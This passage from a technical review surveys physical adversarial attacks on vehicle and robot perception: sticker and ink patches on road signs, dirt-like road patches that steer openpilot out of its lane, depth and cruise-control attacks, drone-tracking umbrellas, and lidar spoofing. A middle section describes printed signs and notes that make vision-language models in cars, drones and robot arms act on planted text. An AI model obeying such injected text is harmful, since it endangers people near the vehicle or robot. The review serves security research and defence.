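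They filmed the altered signs from 30 feet away until the sign left the camera's view, and counted the frames without a detected stop sign:

| Detector | Attack | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, used to compute the pattern | full poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 | two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, not used to compute it | full poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | two stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

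The Faster R-CNN rows measure *transfer*, how well a pattern computed on one network works on another. An attacker who doesn't know the car's network depends on transfer. Even the 18.9% may overstate the attack's success, because Faster R-CNN ran with a default detection threshold of 80%, and a high threshold makes misses more likely. The appearing attack was less developed. Several copies of a sticker on a wall and a cupboard produced false stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

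### Why no error bound covers a missing sign

Suppose a detector keeps only boxes that score at least 0.25. A patch that lowers the score of a sign's best box by just 0.02, from 0.26 to 0.24, removes the sign from the list of objects that the rest of the car acts on.

A bound of the form "error at most η" limits the difference between a reported number and the true one. When the detector misses a sign, there is no reported number. The designers could record the miss as a sign at infinite distance, but then the error exceeds every finite η. When the detector reports a sign that isn't there, it gives a distance, say 20 m, but there is no true distance. A proof that assumes a small distance error therefore also assumes, usually implicitly, that the detector reports every sign that is there and no others.

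Perception contracts handle this better, because a contract can permit or forbid the report "no sign". A car travelling at 25 mph that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 10.4 m to stop. Its contract could permit "no sign" while the stop line is farther away than that and forbid it otherwise. The car either meets this condition or violates it, so a small violation is no safer than a large one. A numerical bound could still help if it applied to the detector's score, one step earlier. If an unaltered sign scores 0.6 and someone proves that no patch of a given size can lower the score by more than 0.1, the detector will still report the sign.

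### Tests on commercial cars

Most published results concern networks that researchers ran on their own computers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks on four commercially available cars, labelled C1 to C4. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, but they name five models that include the four tested: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises stop signs, C2 recognises stop signs and speed limits, and C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, which makes five functions to attack.

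Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that had already transferred between networks in physical tests: the 2018 version of RP2, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), and the 2022 attack *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, which had reportedly worked on one unnamed commercial car. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three. They had no access to the cars' networks, so they computed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. This gave six patterns for each type of sign, and 30 combinations of pattern and function across the five functions.

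The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car drove at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from about 50 m away, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed all the unaltered signs.

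The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and the *Seeing isn't Believing* attack computed on YOLO v5 each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Overall success was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates did not even rank the attacks correctly. The 2022 attack had the highest rate, 89.8%, but never worked, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and one version of it hid the sign from C2 in every run.

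An attacker who picks a pattern and a car function at random would succeed 6.67% of the time, but a competent attacker can do better. Someone who wants to hide stop signs from C2 can rent one, try all six patterns and keep one that works. Wang and colleagues tested their whole set of signs in a little over two hours per car. For a safety argument, the more useful result is that at least one pattern defeated one of the five functions.

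The failures are also uncertain, because three failures in three runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 63% for that combination. Wang and colleagues reply that each run gave the car several chances to detect the sign and that the outcome never varied between runs, which makes a high success rate implausible. Their claim that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is harder to accept, because that figure counts all the cars sold by five brands and they tested only four models.

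### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks did so badly and found that most of the cars keep detected signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past its former position. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as though the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position. Wang and colleagues call this *spatial memorization*.

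When a car stores the signs it detects, hiding a sign becomes harder because the patch has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. Creating a false sign becomes easier, since the patch has to work only once.

Let d be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to store a detection. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) detection moments. If the attack succeeds with probability p at each moment, and the moments are independent, then

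chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of approaches. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment produces a false sign in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of approaches.

A slower car also gets more chances to store a sign. If storing it takes one second, a car covering the last 30 m has about 13 chances at 5 mph and fewer than three at 25 mph. A patch that works 90% of the time on each chance would then hide the sign in 24% of the slower approaches and 75% of the faster ones. Tests at 5 mph may therefore understate the danger of hiding attacks at normal speeds.

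Wang and colleagues re-examined the published attacks using a version of the formulas in which p varies with distance. Against the detector it was designed for, RP2 hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average. But it succeeded in all frames at 25 to 30 m and in only 10% at 5 to 10 m, so the estimated chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach was 6.6%. The hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* succeeded in 87.1% of frames but an estimated 45.1% of approaches. The appearing attack from the same paper succeeded in about a third as many frames but an estimated 87.6% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues tried the patterns on six other detectors, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

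Memory explains only part of the commercial results. C1 did not keep a stop sign in memory for even 20 seconds, the shortest wait in the test, yet all six patterns failed on it too. Poor transfer between networks probably explains much of the rest.

The formula also counts an attack as failed if the car first detects the sign at 5 m. That is reasonable for a dashboard display, but such a late detection is of little use to a car that needs 10.4 m to stop. With one detection moment in each 5 m stretch, the figures in *Seeing isn't Believing* give a 39% chance of hiding the sign all the way and an 81% chance of hiding it until the car is 10 m away. A car that brakes for signs is therefore easier to attack than the 39% figure suggests, though whether it then hits anything depends on its other sensors and on the traffic.

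### Frames are not independent

The 35% and 65% figures depend on errors being independent from one moment to the next, and there is little reason to expect that with a fixed patch. The pattern, the network and the weather stay the same throughout the approach, and the view changes only gradually. If a patch fools the network at 20 m, it will probably still fool it at 19 m.

If successes at different moments are not independent, the success rate per moment is a much weaker guide to the success rate over the whole approach. With ten moments and 90% success at each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout could be anywhere between 0 and 90%. It is 90% if the attack either works at every moment or fails at every moment, for example because it depends on the light that day. It is zero if every approach contains exactly one failure, because a car that remembers signs needs to detect the sign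 only once. For an appearing attack with 10% success per moment, the chance of at least one success during the approach is between 10% and 100%.

When the results depend on conditions shared by a whole approach, multiplying probabilities understates the strength of hiding attacks and overstates that of appearing attacks. The commercial tests are consistent with this, because all three runs agreed in all 30 combinations. If each run of a combination independently had a 35% chance of success, all three would agree only about 32% of the time.

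*Seeing isn't Believing* and both RP2 papers report the share of frames in which the attack worked, which cannot be converted into a chance of hiding a sign from a moving car. The remedy is to count whole approaches to the sign instead of frames, just as the conformal methods score whole runs.

### Ink and edges

Ordinary patches are visible all day, so a road crew may remove them, and they affect every passing car. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems with fluorescent ink that is transparent until ultraviolet light falls on it. The attacker treats the sign in advance and switches on a lamp when the chosen car approaches. Across ten sign-recognition models in low light, the attack succeeded at least 98.31% of the time in creating a false sign or changing a sign's label, and at least 87.81% of the time in hiding one. It also got past five common defences at least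 96.72% of the time. Ambient light weakens the effect, which limits the attack in daylight.

Inspecting the sign by day would not reveal this attack. Data from other cars that drove past would not reveal it either, because a recording made with the lamp off, even ten minutes earlier, would show nothing unusual. The trigger is particularly useful for appearing attacks, because a brief flash may be enough to work against a car that remembers signs.

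Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, hide the patch differently, by confining it to the rim of the sign and matching its colour and texture to the background. Drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle, so they are less likely to notice a change at the edge. The best success rate was 90%, and printed samples still worked from various distances and angles. But these attacks target sign classifiers, so they do not answer the 2017 objection that a car must first find the sign in the scene.

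### Signs that a language model reads

Some experimental cars and robots pass their camera images to a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. Because these models can read text in images, an attacker can use plain words instead of an abstract pattern.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents an automatic search for short phrases and colours that change a model's decision, using only the model's answers. It tests printed signs with a small robotic car facing another vehicle, where the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o answered "proceed" for 4.3% of the photographs. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with a sign on the vehicle and 42.1% with one beside the route. These figures count answers to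 photographs, not collisions. In a closed-loop simulation of emergency landings, a drone always chose a clear roof over a hazardous one when there was no sign. When the hazardous roof carried a sign saying it was safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs.

The robotic car's explanations show how this differs from a patch. GPT-4o correctly identified the vehicle ahead, quoted the sign accurately and mentioned the risk of a collision, but then gave the sign as a reason to drive on. The perception error, as a safety proof defines it, was close to zero. In the notation of the control loop, y was right but the controller h turned it into a dangerous command, and no bound on perception error, however small, rules out that kind of failure.

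Robot arms have a similar weakness. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table where a robot was to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, with one of 20 misleading notes in view. Over 5,670 trials, including controls with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL. Attacks on Gemini succeeded more often when the command spelled out the full sorting rule (41.2%) than when the command was simple (21.3%). In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note.

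Visible notes succeed less often than text fed directly into the model. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of teams of robots, added its text directly to the list of observations, so it describes its success rates as upper limits for real signs, which a robot may misread. The models in the car and sorting tests date from 2024 and 2025, and the gap between Qwen3-VL and the other two suggests that results for newer models could differ a lot in either direction.

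Samarakoon and colleagues also tried three defences. Telling the model to disregard instructions in the scene stopped 75% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model. A second verification step stopped 85% to 100%. Blanking out all text before the image reached the model stopped every attack, but robots sometimes need to read text. In a test with a robot arm in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected GPT-4o moved a toy despite a handwritten warning that its paint was still wet. In another test, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". Blanking out text would have prevented that refusal, but it would also have hidden the wet-paint warning. On a road, it would hide a handwritten detour sign at an accident.

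## Attacks on lane and distance estimates from cameras

Lane position and following distance are measured in metres, so an attack can push an estimate of either past its error bound by a measurable distance. Researchers have produced such errors with real cameras and have shown that errors of this size make cars crash. But few experiments on cars have combined the two, with a physical pattern in front of the camera and the controller acting on the resulting estimate.

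### A dirty patch on the road

Automated lane centring steers a car along the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. A neural network finds the lane lines in each camera image, a planner draws a path midway between them, and a controller steers the car along it. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked the lane centring in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many cars. They computed patterns of pale, dirt-like marks for a road patch 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long. The true lane lines remained visible on the patch, and the marks were always dimmer than the lines. The network still detected a lane that bent to one side, and the controller followed it.

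A proof of lane keeping can tolerate little error. If the controller steers until the reported offset from the lane centre is zero, a constant error of e metres leaves the car e metres off centre. A centred car reaches the edge of its lane after moving 0.735 m sideways on a highway and 0.285 m on a local road, according to Sato and colleagues' figures for typical American cars and lanes. The error bound has to be smaller than these distances, whereas the braking car could tolerate an error of 2 m.

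An error in a single image barely moves the car. The version of openpilot in the study updated its steering every 10 ms and could change the angle by only 0.25° each time. Even if one image led the controller to request 90°, the car would move sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph before the next image arrived. A proof that requires |v(k)| ≤ b at every step would no longer apply after that one image, even though the car would be in no danger. The error has to persist to do harm. *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025), therefore grades attacks by how continuously they work and gives the top grade only to attacks that succeed in at least 90% of frames.

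### Why the pattern depends on the car's motion

A road patch can cause a persistent error only if it still works after the car has begun to turn. Each time the patch works, the car moves sideways, so the camera records the next stretch of patch from a new position and angle. The attacker can't optimise the pattern on a recording of the road alone, because the recording contains the images the camera would capture if the attack failed.

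Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the drive while optimising the patch. They converted each recorded image to a view from above and inserted the patch. They ran the lane-centring software on the first altered image and fed its steering command into equations of motion, which gave the car's position at the next frame. They then shifted and rotated the next overhead view to match that position, converted it back to the camera's perspective and ran the software again. After the last frame, they adjusted the patch's pattern to increase the planned path's total bend over all frames, then repeated the simulation. The attack takes account of the control loop's physics f and controller h as well as the network.

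The full method had a much higher success rate than two simpler attacks of equal area: a pattern optimised over many views of a single frame, and solid white lines painted across the lane. The comparison below gives the success rates for all three.

| Length of patch | Full method | Single frame | Painted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

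The main evaluation used 40 ten-second recordings of real driving and tested one attack to the left and one to the right on each. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common figure for a driver's average reaction time. At least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, and the successful ones took about 0.9 seconds on average to move the car out of its lane. With a 2.5-second reaction time, a driver who noticed the drift as soon as it began would touch the wheel about 1.6 seconds after the car had left the lane.

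Those tests ran entirely in software, with computed motion and synthesised images. Three further experiments covered other parts of the chain. In a 1:12 scale model with a printed road and patch, images from the real openpilot camera led to a steering request of 24.5° to the left, compared with 23.4° in the calculation and 0.9° to the right without the patch. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. Sato and colleagues also drove a Toyota Camry at 28 mph past cardboard boxes beside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal runs.

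No patch lay on the road in the Camry test. The team injected the false lane estimates, taken from the simulator, directly into the software. The scale model shows that a printed pattern can produce the error, and the Camry shows that the error causes a collision, but nobody in the study drove a real car over a full-size patch. The result is still bad news for a safety argument that relies on backup systems. The lane-departure warning used the same corrupted lane estimates and stayed silent. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the car's own emergency braking never activated. (Cardboard boxes are not the cars and pedestrians that such braking mainly looks for, so the ten failures may overstate the problem.)

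A network's ordinary errors may also add to the effect of an attack as the vehicle drifts. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, computed the starting states from which an aircraft that taxies by camera would leave the runway. The network's errors were unusually large when the aircraft was near the edge and pointing away from the centreline, because the image then contained little of the runway. Their study involved no attacker, but if an attacker can push an aircraft into that region, the network's own errors may then take it off the runway.

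One mitigation makes the car rely less on the network when its predictions are uncertain. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) reports that this reduced sideways deviation by 55% to 91% in closed-loop simulations of openpilot, depending on the patch. If an unprotected car would drift 1.5 m, a 55% reduction leaves about 0.67 m, which is just within the highway limit but far over the local-road limit.

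### How a few pixels become metres

Distance estimates have a geometric weakness. An object of height H at distance Z has an image height of

h = fH/Z,

where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, the rear of a car 1.5 m tall is 45.0 pixels high at 33.3 m and 42.5 pixels high at 35.3 m. A system that judged distance only from apparent size would therefore exceed the 2 m bound of the braking example if it measured the car about two and a half pixels too small. At 7 m, the same 2 m error would take nearly 48 pixels. Neural networks use other cues too, such as where the wheels meet the road, but they can't avoid the loss of detail with distance.

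Many attacks target monocular depth estimation, in which a network assigns a distance to every pixel of a single image. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020), by its own account the first such physical attack, used a printed pattern placed in the scene. *APARATE* (2023) criticises the early patches as weak because they changed the estimated depth of only a small part of the target. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a later, more effective patch by Cheng and colleagues that caused a mean depth error of more than 6 m and defeated a 3D object detector 93% of the time.

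In the physical tests in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024), the target car stood 7 m from the camera and the distance errors exceeded 7 m. These must have been overestimates, since a reported distance can't be negative. If the braking car overestimated the distance by 7 m when it had to decide whether to brake, it would hit the obstacle at about 7.7 m/s. But it makes that decision more than 33 m from the obstacle, where a patch fills far fewer pixels than at 7 m, and by 7 m it should have been braking for some time. The test shows that a static estimate can be badly wrong at close range, but not what a moving car would do.

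### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, so a false distance estimate directly affects the throttle and brakes. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, attacked this function in openpilot by using software to alter pixels within the image of the lead vehicle after the camera had recorded it. This requires malware or access to the car's internal network, and so a much stronger attacker than one who can only print a patch. An earlier attack used a physical patch, but it was large and conspicuous and covered the back of a truck.

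With the car parked 10 to 50 m behind another, the altered pixels changed the estimated distance by an average of 16.2 m, about eight times the 2 m bound. On the road, they added an average of 15.3 m. If the distance were overestimated by 16.2 m, the braking car would start to slow down 19.1 m from the obstacle and hit it at about 13 m/s (47 km/h).

The attack's timing mattered as much as its size. The attack waited until the car was both close to the lead vehicle and faster than it. In 1,000 simulated runs without emergency braking or a driver, every attack caused a collision. The same pixel changes at random times succeeded in only 3.5% of runs, and random pixel changes at the right times in 0.7%. Lin and colleagues' results with a simulated rover also suggest that random errors seldom form the pattern over time that causes harm.

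Zhou and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test on a real car, a Lexus running openpilot. The Lexus approached a dummy car pulled by two small robots. The dummy was made of plastic pipe and had a photograph of a car's rear attached. Without the attack, the Lexus slowed down and followed the dummy. Under attack, it hit the dummy even though emergency braking had activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, which is again less time than the average driver needs.

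A newer version of openpilot did no better against errors of this size. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated version 0.9.7 and injected errors taken from earlier attacks. The reported distance was 10 m too large when the lead vehicle was within 80 m, rising to 38 m too large within 20 m. For attacks on steering, they altered the desired curvature of the path by 3% while the car crossed the supposed patch. Without safeguards, all the attacked runs ended in an accident, compared with 12 of 120 runs without an attack. The safeguards then prevented the following shares of accidents:

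| Safeguard | Distance attack | Lane attack |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the corrupted data | 19% | 40% |
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 41% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% |
| Driver who reacts after 1 second | 53% | 78% |

Independent emergency braking did not fully protect against distance attacks in Zhou and colleagues' simulations. Even with a separate, uncorrupted camera for emergency braking and a simulated driver, their attack caused a collision in 48.7% of runs, because the car's speed and distance changed so gradually that the brakes came on too late. The two teams share some members but used different simulators, speeds and versions of openpilot, so the 100% result may not hold in other conditions. In both sets of simulations, emergency braking did little against a distance attack when it relied on the same corrupted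 camera data.

Chen and colleagues injected errors of 10 to 38 m into version 0.9.7 instead of computing patches for it. Their results show what happens if a patch can cause errors that large in that version, but not whether a patch can.

### Drones that follow a person

The most complete evidence comes from drones. Many consumer drones that follow a person by camera keep a fixed distance by flying forwards or backwards so that the box around the person stays the same size in the image. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracking network draw the box too small. The drone then flies closer, as it would if the person were moving away.

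If the box is a fraction s of its proper size, the formula for apparent size implies that the drone settles at s times the intended distance. With an intended distance of 10 m and s = 0.4, the drone comes to within 4 m while still estimating 10 m. As with the road patch, the pattern has to keep working as the view changes, since the umbrella fills more of the image as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues therefore optimised the pattern to shrink the box progressively.

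The researchers first tested the umbrella on a drone they had built, which ran a tracking network they knew. The umbrella always pulled the drone close enough for someone to capture it, attack its sensors at short range or make it crash. The attack also worked on three commercial drones whose software they did not know, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, and those demonstrations ended with a capture or a crash. In the commercial tests, a printed object caused the error, the manufacturer's own controller responded to it, and the drone moved. No published test has yet shown all three steps for a car and a full-size road patch.

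### Light and sound aimed at the camera

An attacker can also interfere with how the camera records the road and vehicles without altering either. Of these attacks, projecting an image is the most similar to using a patch. According to *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), phantom lane lines from a drone's projector or a digital billboard can make a lane detector detect lanes that don't exist. If the projector points at the lens instead of the road, reflections between the lens elements can add a faint image that isn't in the scene.

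A strong enough laser saturates the pixels it hits, and the excess can spread to neighbouring pixels, wiping out a lane line or the edge of a car. Near-infrared light also helps the attacker because people can't see it, but silicon image sensors respond to it unless a filter blocks it.

An attacker can use flickering light to exploit the rolling shutter found in most inexpensive cameras, which exposes an image row by row instead of all at once. Suppose a camera takes 20 ms to scan 1,000 rows while a lamp flickers 500 times a second. The lamp completes ten cycles during the scan, so the image contains ten bright and ten dark bands, although a person sees a steady light. If the flicker is synchronised with the camera, the bands stay in the same rows from image to image, so the disturbance can persist, as a lane error must to be dangerous.

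Sound can disrupt the motion sensors that many cameras use for image stabilisation. These sensors contain a tiny mass on springs, and sound at its natural frequency makes the mass vibrate as though the camera were shaking. The stabiliser then compensates for motion that never happened, which blurs the image. In *SoK*, a survey of spoofing attacks on robotic vehicles, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) describe how false motion data leads to blurred images, then to misclassified objects and dangerous driving decisions.

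*TPatch* (2024) describes a printed patch that misleads the network only when an acoustic signal distorts the camera's images, much as the fluorescent ink on road signs needed an ultraviolet lamp. Its success rate was as high as 100% in outdoor tests with a real vehicle. The tests measured object recognition, so they do not give an error in metres.

The range of such attacks determines how long an error can last. Xu and colleagues sort attacks only by whether their range is above or below 5 m, and they place both light projection and attacks on motion sensors above it. That threshold is low for a moving car. A car at 20 m/s covers the last 5 m to a roadside lamp in 0.25 seconds, well short of the 0.9 seconds that the road patch needed. The device has to work from much farther away or travel with the target, for instance on the vehicle in front.

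### Current driving systems

Most of the evidence on cars concerns software that has since changed. Sato and colleagues tested versions of openpilot from around 2019, and patterns computed for one lane-detection network also worked on the others they tried 63% of the time on average. According to *Lao Siji* (2026), a recent production version called Cinque uses an image encoder with 353 million parameters, followed by a network that combines images over time and outputs a driving plan. Nobody appears to have published a test of the road patch on Cinque, so it is unclear whether the attack would fail to reproduce, as one on road signs did.

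The new design could make attacks easier or harder. In the setup *Lao Siji* describes, each decision draws on eight pairs of images taken 0.2 seconds apart, so images taken before the patch came into view may weaken its effect at first. But the network now outputs the driving plan directly, so an attacker may no longer need to distort the detected lane lines to change it. The model still estimates the lead vehicle's position for cruise control, so distance attacks have the same kind of target as before.

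Researchers have begun to test patches on end-to-end planners, networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked several of them on driving logs from NAVSIM, a public benchmark. The patches mainly caused frontal collisions. In the detailed test on one log, they never made a planner leave the road or drive the wrong way. In the lane-centring attack, by contrast, the only effect was to make the car leave its lane. The patches lowered the driving score of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%. That planner did much worse when the attacker could change the digital image directly, so *Off the Rails* attributes the small drop to the limits of a single pattern that has to work in every scene, not to general robustness.

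## Lidar spoofing

*Spoofing* means feeding a sensor a false physical signal that it registers as real. For lidar, that signal is usually a pulse of infrared light. Lidar measures distance directly, so an attacker with a laser can falsify the measurement before any network processes it, whereas the camera attacks make a network misread a scene.

### How a pulse becomes a point

The common type of lidar fires a short laser pulse, waits for the echo and converts the round-trip time t into a distance:

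d = c·t/2

Here c is the speed of light, and the 2 accounts for the light travelling out and back. A shift of 100 nanoseconds in the echo's arrival changes the measured distance by 15 m. The braking car's 2 m error bound corresponds to a shift of about 13 nanoseconds.

The lidar repeats this measurement in thousands of directions. The Velodyne VLP-16, a 2016 model and the target of most early attacks, has 16 lasers at vertical angles 2° apart. It fires them 2.3 microseconds apart while the unit rotates. After each pulse it waits about 667 nanoseconds for an echo, which is long enough for light to return from 100 m away. Each echo produces one point, placed in the direction the laser was facing at a distance calculated from the delay. Together the points form a *point cloud*, which a neural network uses to detect cars and people.

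The receiver of a basic lidar can't distinguish its own laser's pulses from another laser's. If a false pulse of the right wavelength arrives while the receiver is active, and is stronger than the real echo, the lidar uses the false one. A false pulse that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the lidar fires produces a point at 30 m, whatever is there. The attacker can move that point nearer or farther along the beam, but not sideways.

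*Injection*, an appearing attack, places points where there is no object so that the network reports one. *Removal*, a hiding attack, moves a real object's points elsewhere so that the network misses the object. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) points out that a lidar treats a missing return as empty space, so a gap in the point cloud doesn't look suspicious in itself. For the braking car, an injected obstacle only causes an early stop, while removal produces the worst case in the earlier table, an impact at 20 m/s.

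### From ten false points to a whole false car

In 2015, Petit and colleagues demonstrated the first lidar spoofing attack by sending a lidar's own pulses back to it late. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes the result as two ghost walls in different places. Such a relay can't create an object closer than the attacker. If the attacker stands 30 m away, the pulse takes 100 nanoseconds to arrive and the reply takes another 100, so the lidar measures at least 30 m, and any delay in the device adds to that distance. The false object also appears in the attacker's direction, so the attacker is the nearer obstacle.

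To create a closer point, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire and send a pulse before the lidar's own light arrives. This is possible with the VLP-16 because it fires in a fixed rhythm. In 2017, Shin and colleagues detected one pulse, timed their false pulses to match later ones, and managed to create ten points in a single horizontal line. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) notes that this is harder than relaying, since the false pulse has to arrive within a short time window.

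Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, raised the number of spoofed points to about 100 across 8° of horizontal angle. About 60 of them were stable. They recorded the false points indoors, added them to point clouds from real roads, and ran the perception software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, on the result. Apollo reported no false obstacle. They then tried 100 positions around the car and 100 random shapes of 160 points each, but these also failed because a narrow strip of points did not look enough like a car.

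They therefore searched for patterns that exploited the network. Apollo divided the ground around the car into 512 × 512 cells, summarised the points in each cell, and used the network to estimate the probability that the cell belonged to an obstacle. The search shifted, rotated and rescaled the recorded points to raise that probability about 5 m ahead of the car. Ordinary optimisation succeeded 30% of the time, because it often got stuck on patterns that no small change could improve. Starting the search from many different positions raised the success rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept another car stopped at a traffic light after it turned green.

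This attack required full knowledge of the network. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) made 20 patterns that fooled a newer version of Apollo, but none of them fooled either of two other detectors. A real car that close returns about 2,000 points, yet 60 had been enough to fool Apollo. Their explanation is that detectors learn to recognise cars that are mostly hidden behind other cars, and such cars return few points. A car with nothing in front of it can't return so few, but the detectors did not check whether anything was in the way.

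An attacker can exploit this without knowing the network, by copying the few points that a mostly hidden car would return and placing them directly ahead. An attack with 60 points succeeded about 80% of the time on all three detectors, and the equipment could by then produce 200 stable points across 10°. Sun and colleagues also proposed two defences. Checking for laser beams that pass through space the supposed car should fill cut the success rate to 5.5%. Redesigning the network to make more use of the lidar's own viewpoint cut it to 2.3%.

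Both defences rely on the false car having too few points for its position. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) showed that this shortage of points was due to the earlier researchers' equipment. With better optics and more precise timing, they injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80° into the same VLP-16. A convincing car directly ahead takes about 2,000 points and 15°, so they could draw the whole car and did not need to exploit a weakness in the network. They also drew a person and a line of text. Individual points were off by about 10 cm, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 cm from one scan to the next.

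Sato and colleagues found that daylight and distance barely weakened spoofing at up to 10 m, the longest distance they tested. Earlier work had reported that both made it much weaker, and they suspect that the laser beam used in that work had spread out too much. A safety argument might easily have relied on the earlier result.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars and could draw a shape of their choice only on the VLP-16. The newer VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so false points came in pairs at equal distances. The six lidars from 2019 onwards each had one of two features that manufacturers had added to prevent interference between neighbouring lidars.

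The first is *timing randomisation*, in which the lidar randomly varies the pause between pulses. An attacker can still send a pulse while the lidar is receiving, but doesn't know when the lidar last fired, so the false point appears at an unpredictable distance. Across the five lidars with this feature, the standard deviation of that distance ranged from 1.5 m on the Robosense Helios to 110 m on the Leddar Pixell.

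The team then simulated injection attacks with these errors on five detectors trained on the same public dataset. Without randomisation, the attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the detector. Randomisation lowered the average success rates to between 16% and 34%. Training data mattered even more. The detector PointPillars detected the false car 10% of the time when trained on Apollo's data and 100% of the time when trained on nuScenes, another driving dataset. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so even a badly scattered pattern was enough to produce a detection.

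*Pulse fingerprinting*, the second feature, lets the lidar distinguish its own pulses from others. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement and appears to use the gap between them as a code, rejecting echoes with the wrong gap. Sato and colleagues inferred this from the pulses they measured, because Hesai doesn't publish the design. Randomly timed false pulses sometimes had the right gap by chance, and 113 false points got through. In simulations, 100 random points from the shape of a car were nearly as effective as the full shape, and the fingerprint reduced injection success by only 3% on average. It reduced removal success by 63% on average, because a real car that loses about 100 points still has most of its points.

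Defending against the two types of attack therefore requires opposite choices in detector design. A detector that recognises a car from ten points is hard to blind but easy to fool with a ghost. Requiring more points reduces the risk from ghosts, but the detector then loses real cars more easily. Training the detector differently can shift the balance, but protection against both has to come mostly from the sensor.

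A more complex fingerprint is the obvious improvement, and the 2020 survey describes a proposal to generate one with a cryptographic circuit. Eye safety makes this difficult, because using twice as many pulses of the same strength per measurement exposes people nearby to twice as much laser power. Weaker pulses would avoid that but shorten the lidar's range.

### Removing objects without timing

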